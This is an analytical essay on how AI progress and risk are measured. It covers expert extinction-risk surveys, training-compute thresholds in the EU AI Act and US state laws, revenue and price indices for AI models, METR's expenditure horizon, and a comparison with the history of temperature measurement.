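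A 2021 survey of AI safety specialists had produced similar figures, with medians of 20% and 30% for its two questions and means of about 30% and 40%. Its questions covered any outcome that left the future drastically less valuable than it could have been, whether or not anyone died, and only 44 of about 117 people replied. The two surveys therefore give no clear evidence of a trend among specialists either.

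Individual estimates attract more attention than surveys, and often come with different time limits. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the odds that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. IMD's page cites a 10% estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. If the risk were the same every year, a probability *p* over *T* years would imply a yearly risk of

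$$1-(1-p)^{1/T}$$

| Estimate | Risk per year | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 10 years | 1.05% | 65% |
| 10% in 30 years | 0.35% | 30% |
| 5% in 100 years | 0.05% | 5% |

The first estimate is only twice the last as a headline figure, but about 20 times as high per year. The yearly comparison assumes a constant risk, which is unrealistic because most people who give such estimates expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable AI. In that case the 10-year and 100-year figures might be much closer, but a reader still needs to know the period before comparing them.

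Nobody can check these probabilities against a record of past extinctions, so their second digit means very little. But they do show that many people who build or study AI do not regard the risk as negligible. 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026) reports that Daniel Holz, a physicist who helps to set the Doomsday Clock, responded to a 10% estimate by saying he was glad the world could finally discuss such risks. The difference between 5% and 16% hardly matters for starting that discussion, but it matters a great deal for deciding how much progress to give up in exchange for safety.

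### Computing power as a legal trigger

Unlike a survey estimate such as "10% doom", a compute threshold can determine when a law applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the rules, lists the resulting duties, including risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reporting of serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high.

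Lawmakers chose computation because it is related to capability and they can count it before anyone knows what a model can do. A common approximation is

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The German article cites the same figure from Austria's regulator. The model is equally dangerous in Europe and the United States, but this figure puts it above the European threshold and below the American ones.

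Developers can also calculate the total from their hardware. If 10,000 chips each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they pass 10²⁵ operations after 29 days and 10²⁶ after about ten months. Unlike a clock, grade or survey, a compute threshold therefore lets a company know in advance whether the rules will apply, and lets an inspector with access to its records check. The threshold also excludes small developers, who cannot afford such training runs.

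But operations measure effort, not danger. As the German article points out, an efficient model below the threshold can have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. This problem grows as methods improve. Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year:

| Years after setting the threshold | Operations needed for a capability that first took 10²⁵ | Original operations needed to match a new model at the threshold |
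|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, a developer could reach the original level of capability with a 27th of the computation, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, companies spend more on training, so more models cross the threshold each year. Over time, it misses some models with a given capability and stops singling out the leading ones. Raising it would single out the leading models again, but only for a while, and it would miss more of the models that reach the same capability with less computation. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would outgrow a tenfold increase in the threshold in 20 months.

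Training totals also leave out computation at the time of use, when a model can reason for longer, make several attempts or work alongside copies of itself. Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the Artificial Analysis index, for example, differ widely between low and high effort without any extra training. The European total does, however, include computation that developers use before release to generate training data, so they cannot avoid the threshold just by moving work from one phase of training to another.

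The Act has provisions for some of these problems. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the statute's definitions every year from 2027.

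Revision of the threshold has been slow. In August 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. That October its research arm released six reports on how to classify and regulate general-purpose models, covering training computation and possible additional criteria, including safety benchmarks and a model's reach (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). But in April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments, and that tens of models could soon cross the threshold.

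Even the number of models above the threshold is uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance blog, reported 12 in April 2026 and more than 30 a month later (*Epoch AI May 7 Data*, 2026), crediting Epoch AI both times. Developers are unlikely to have trained more than 18 such models in a month, so the two counts probably include different models or use different standards of evidence. A real increase would show that large training runs had become more common, but not that the danger had grown in proportion.

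These details now have financial consequences. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendments postponed many rules for high-risk systems but not the duties on general-purpose models. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect those models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk and one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ is not, though the two differ by 2% in computation and perhaps not at all in capability.

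## Whether any single indicator avoids distortion

Training computation at least has a clear unit, because an arithmetic operation is the same in every model, whereas the size of a point on most benchmarks depends on which tasks the designers chose. One proposed remedy is to use such scores only for rough rankings, and to judge the size and speed of changes from measures whose units mean something outside the test.

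### Measures with natural units

Task length, the time workers save by using AI, and the profit an AI agent earns all have such a unit. Readers can tell that a profit of $200 is twice a profit of $100 without a statistical model. Supporters of this remedy doubt that combining many benchmarks into one index would work as well. Because the tests share distortions, 20 benchmarks with the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent observations.

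Stricter critics accept that these units are real but deny that they are units of capability. If hours were units of capability, Claude Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all earlier progress combined. An item response model does not solve this, because the spacing of its scale comes from an assumed logistic curve. These critics consider economic measures the least bad. Money is not proportional to capability either, but many people who ask how much better AI has become want to know what the improvement is worth, and money is the right unit for that.

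An indicator with a natural unit may still have no settled value. In a July note on measuring AI's contribution to AI research, METR (2026) lists self-reported productivity gains of about twofold in one of its own studies and about fourfold at Anthropic, but urges great caution with both. It also cites evidence that people working with AI can do worse than people working alone.

*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls the trend in Epoch AI's index very useful for detecting acceleration, but leaves open what the underlying quantity means. Epoch AI hopes that a point on the index might one day translate into an amount of revenue, which would make an acceleration easier to interpret.

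### Gaps that close on one measure and grow on another

Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on how people value a gain, so they do not look for one correct unit. They also argue that closely related measures of the same models can support opposite predictions. Their main example is the gap between a leading developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, and a developer on a fixed budget. With better chips and methods, effective computing power grows exponentially for both, but faster for the leader.

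Let *P*(*C*) be the performance that a developer gets from effective computing power *C*. If the leader's power grows by a factor of *b* each year and the follower's by a factor of *a*, the gap after *t* years is

$$\text{gap}(t) = P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0), \qquad b > a > 1$$

If performance has a maximum, this gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the same limit, though the leader gets close to it first. If performance has no maximum, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. The proof assumes that performance never falls as computing power grows and, for unbounded measures, that the slope of *P* against log log *C* eventually moves in only one direction.

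To see where the boundary comes from, suppose the leader's power grows ninefold a year and the follower's threefold. After many years, the logarithm of the leader's power is about twice that of the follower's, because log 9 is twice log 3. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference of about 0.69 (ln 2), so a measure that grows exactly like log log *C* keeps a constant gap.

Few unbounded measures in common use grow as slowly as log log *C*, which rises by the same amount when *C* goes from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations as when it goes from 10¹² to 10²⁴. If a measure has no ceiling and rises noticeably whenever developers multiply their computing power by ten, the leader will usually keep its advantage.

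Suppose the leader's error rate is 1% and the follower's is 10%, and that some years later they are 0.01% and 1%:

| Measure | Leader and follower at first | Leader and follower later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 99% and 90% | 99.99% and 99% | Falls from 9 points to about 1 |
| Error rate | 1% and 10% | 0.01% and 1% | Ratio rises from 10 to 100 |
| "Nines" of reliability | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | Rises from 1 to 2 |
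| Length of job with an even chance of success | 69 steps and 7 steps | 6,931 steps and 69 steps | Rises from 62 steps to 6,862 |

The last row assumes that each step fails independently at the given error rate. People who want to delegate the longest possible job now have a much stronger reason to pay for the leading model, while those who need 99% accuracy on a fixed kind of question no longer have any reason to.

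Chess programs illustrate both situations. On one standard scale of playing strength, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. If a champion has a strength of 1 and two programs have strengths of 1,000 and 1,000,000, the programs beat the champion in 99.9% and 99.9999% of games. The champion loses almost every game to either program, but the stronger program beats the weaker one in 99.9% of games. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so the difference between programs no longer matters to anyone whose opponents are human.

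The theorem describes the long run and gives no dates. Even on a bounded measure, the gap usually grows before it shrinks. Suppose two developers start with a time horizon of one hour, which doubles every six months for the leader and every year for the follower. METR's formula with a slope of 1 gives these success rates on a four-hour task:

| Year | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Gap in success rate | Gap in time horizon |
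|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 0 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17 points | 2 hours |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 12 hours |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 27 points | 56 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 18 points | 240 hours |
| 6 | 99.9% | 94% | 6 points | 4,032 hours |

For the first two years, the leader pulls away on both measures. Convergence could take far longer than in this example. If halving the error rate takes 90 times as much effective computing power, cutting it from 10% to 1% takes about three million times as much. A developer whose effective computing power triples every year would need almost 14 years.

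Whether a measure is bounded matters for policy, because export controls on advanced chips can keep a rival permanently behind on an unbounded measure but only delay it on a bounded one. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangers depend mostly on a threshold, such as reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability. Developers on small budgets will eventually cross such a threshold too. Other dangers may have no ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach, or the expected harm when a bounded rate of misbehaviour is multiplied by growing severity. If a contract goes to whichever model is best, only the ranking matters, however small the lead. The theorem by Fogelson and colleagues does not cover that case.

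This approach works without a true scale of capability, but it requires people to say what they value before they look at the chart. People who value different things will disagree about whether the gap is closing.

### Revenue

Money should be a favourable test for the idea of natural units, since everyone agrees on what a dollar is. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that investors follow the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

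Annualised revenue is a projection, often one month's sales multiplied by 12. If a company normally earns $3 billion a month but earns $4 billion in the month of a popular launch, this figure rises from $36 billion to $48 billion, even if sales return to normal the next month. OpenAI's version instead combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

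In late September 2026, several outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* then relayed a Financial Times report that the company had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. The higher figure came from investors who tried to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's.

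Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales through partners differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so if the provider kept $20, OpenAI's revenue would be $80. Under either method, the company would have $80 left after the provider's cut. An accounting professor told Axios that neither method is necessarily wrong, because the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

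Putting both companies on the same basis does not produce a single gap either. At the beginning of September, Anthropic expected to exceed $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. A source told Axios that counting only its own share would reduce Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. For OpenAI, going from $50 billion to $70 billion implies an increase of 40% in the other direction. If that percentage also applied at the beginning of the month, the comparison would look like this:

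| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $65 billion | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| Both count only their own share | $59–61 billion | $40 billion | $19–21 billion |
| Both count partner sales in full | $65 billion | $56 billion | $9 billion |

Anthropic leads in every row, but its lead in the second row is more than twice its lead in the third. The third row is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that the mix of sales did not change during September.

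Growth rates are safer as long as the method stays the same. If partner sales remain a constant share of the total, revenue that triples on one basis also triples on the other. Mixing the two bases gives a misleading rate. Someone who compared $40 billion in August with $70 billion in September would find growth of 75% in about a month, while OpenAI's own method gives about 25%.

Revenue is also a poor guide to capability over short periods. OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about where it had been two months earlier, even though it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models at the top of Epoch's index. Hindustan Times attributes the slowdown largely to that model's weak debut. Customers may have cared about something the index does not measure, or may have been buying from Anthropic instead.

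This makes a fixed conversion rate between index points and dollars unlikely. Suppose each company's best model gained 14 points a year, Epoch's recent rate for leading models. Each point would then correspond to about 8% more revenue for OpenAI, given its threefold growth, and about 17% more for Anthropic, whose revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. The two periods overlap only partly, but the difference is too large for one rate to fit both companies.

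### Prices at constant quality

Revenue also combines how much AI people buy with the price they pay for it. If spending stays flat while prices fall, customers are getting more AI. Working out how much more requires a price index, which for AI depends on a measure of capability.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built several such indices from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, and estimated capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. The simplest kind, a matched-model index, follows the price of each model from month to month. But developers rarely cut the price of an old model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, and a matched-model index does not capture that improvement.

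A hedonic index, which economists also use for computers, tries to include it. Zhu's version fits this equation to the price *p* of model *e* in month *t*:

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *β* is how much the logarithm of the price rises with each unit of capability, and *ε* is the remaining error. The month effect *δ* measures how prices change at constant capability. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, and a new, more capable model also costs $10, although the usual pattern of prices would put it at $20. The matched-model index records no change, while the hedonic index treats the new model as half price.

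From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). Zhu's main hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.89). If spending had stayed flat for a year, customers would have received 7% more AI by the first measure and 67% more by the second. The average posted price rose slightly over the period, so the entire quality-adjusted fall came from better models.

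Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. An earlier version of Zhu's study reported a yearly fall of 0.73 because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so Zhu concluded that the apparent fall in August came from the change of source, and removed the month.

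The result also depends on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had trained on the questions. Zhu removed the six and recalculated everything, using three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of the errors | Yearly fall with all ten benchmarks | Without the six |
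|---|---|---|
| Draw several plausible capabilities for each model (the method chosen in advance) | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Treat every estimate as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two scales, but the price index also depends on the distances between models. The yearly fall shrank by 0.40 and 0.51 under the last two methods, and by 0.17 under the first, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on either scale. With exact estimates, however, one standard deviation corresponded to a typical difference of 1.00 in log price with all ten benchmarks and only 0.48 without the six.

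In all six estimates, quality-adjusted prices fell about 5 to 12 times as fast as matched-model prices. The estimates don't determine whether a statistical agency should record a fall of 30% or nearly 60%.

The figure also depends on whether the product being priced is a token or a result. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 80% to 90%. Zhu looked at the price of a token across a wide range of models and over a different period.

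Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example in which the price per token rose while the price per result fell. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell to about a third, but the number of tokens fell to about a ninth, so each token must have cost almost three times as much.

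Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task rose or fell. Estimates of the yearly change ranged from a rise of 0.79 to a fall of 0.58 in logarithms, and every confidence interval included zero. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a finding about the price per task that appeared in the study's first version.

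### How much to spend before people are cheaper

METR's expenditure horizon also expresses performance in dollars, as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR proposed it partly because the time horizon counts only passes and failures and does not fully specify how much money a model may spend.

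METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved to calculate that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, with budgets of up to $10,000 each.

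GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The highest was $3,300, for Claude Opus 4.8. But this figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Improvement by Opus 4.8 at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.3% |
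| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.4% |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the result for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead at the lowest cost. The last column, calculated by dividing the horizon by the human cost, changes much less between the second and third rows. By then Opus 4.8 had found most of the improvement it would find, so a higher human cost moved the crossing point to a much larger budget but hardly raised the improvement.

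METR acknowledges this sensitivity but still considers choosing some yardstick useful, because it reduces a whole curve to one number in a principled way. That defence is reasonable for comparing agents on the same problem with the same human cost, but weaker for a headline such as "AI is cheaper than people up to $3,300". The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8, since some of its changes were too brittle to be useful.

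The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* stresses that the measure also leaves out people and AI working together, the usual arrangement in research. The measure also stops working if agents improve so much that their progress no longer slows down faster than a human's as spending grows, because the curves then never cross and there is no horizon to report. If this held across leading AI research, which METR notes would meet many definitions of automated research, the measure would be unavailable when people most wanted it.

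### The example of temperature

Scientists have solved a similar problem in measuring temperature. Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into equal degrees. But liquids expand unevenly, so when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read about 44. The two thermometers gave the same ranking of which of two baths was hotter, but different results for whether one temperature increase was as large as another.

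The philosopher Hasok Chang has described how physicists improved temperature measurement without a correct thermometer to check the others against, relying at each step on the imperfect thermometers of the step before. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault trusted air more. Lord Kelvin later used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and physicists used that definition to correct their instruments.

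AI researchers could apply Regnault's test now by building the same index from two separate sets of benchmarks and comparing the distances between models. Zhu's recalculation comes close to this, and the distances on its two scales did not agree closely enough for a price index. Those scales shared many benchmarks, so entirely separate sets might disagree even more.

AI measurement has some advantages over early thermometry. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, reset it, and change one part of its training while keeping the rest the same. Loss falls in a regular way as computing power increases, and scores on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. A theory that explained this relation might eventually supply a unit of capability.

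However, AI has no fixed reference point like the boiling point of water. A benchmark that seems to offer one can leak into training data, and designers keep replacing old tests with ones suited to the latest models. AI measures also disagree much more than thermometers did. Alcohol and mercury thermometers differed by a few degrees, whereas AI progress is a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on another. Physicists needed more than a century to develop a sound temperature scale even though they were trying to measure one quantity, while "AI capability" may be a loose name for many. A sound scale for something narrow, such as predicting text or completing well-defined programming tasks, therefore seems much more likely than one for capability in general.

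### Instead of a single number

The simplest alternative is to publish several indicators together. A developer could report the score, the error rate and the success rate on long jobs, or revenue with and without partners' shares. Readers could then see whether a claim depends on the choice of measure. They would still have to decide which indicator matters, and anyone making a yes-or-no decision would have to combine them. Indicators that share a distortion can also appear to confirm each other independently. Still, more tests add information. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one staff member suggests that people can now answer a smaller share of their questions with benchmarks, while another argues that there is more to learn from benchmarks as models become more capable.

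Milestones avoid the problem of distance because they record only whether AI has done something yet. Epoch's *9 big questions* mentions a real café owned and operated by an AI agent, and a collection of unsolved mathematical problems chosen because they may require new ideas. Solving one of those problems would be meaningful even without a scale of mathematical ability. But a milestone gives little warning, because nobody can tell beforehand whether AI will reach it in a month or in ten years. Once reached, it provides no further information. It must also be strictly defined in advance, including how much human help is allowed and how many attempts count.

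Unlike a score or a price alone, a chart of performance against cost can show that one model is better at $1 per task and another at $100, or that a new record came mostly from spending more. This matters for time horizons, because leading models now cost much more per task than their predecessors. Redwood Research estimates that at their 50% horizons models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. If attempts fail independently, each success takes two attempts on average, which brings the cost to about 6% of human labour, plus the cost of spotting the failures. However, the curves on such a chart can cross, so it may not show a single best model. The chart is also expensive to produce, and list prices may differ from what large customers pay.

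The most precise option is a measure built for one decision. Suppose a company checks every job that an AI model does and repeats the ones that fail. If attempts are independent, the average cost of an accepted job is

$$\frac{\text{cost of one attempt} + \text{cost of checking it}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Model A costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while model B costs $15 and succeeds 95% of the time. If checking each attempt costs $20, an accepted job costs about $31 with A and $37 with B. If checking costs $60, an accepted job costs about $81 with A and $79 with B. Which model is cheaper depends on the company's own cost of checking, so no benchmark score can determine the choice, and the result is of little use to anyone else. A hospital that cannot reliably detect a wrong answer needs a different formula, and the company has to recalculate its own result whenever prices,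 models or its staff's checking speed change.
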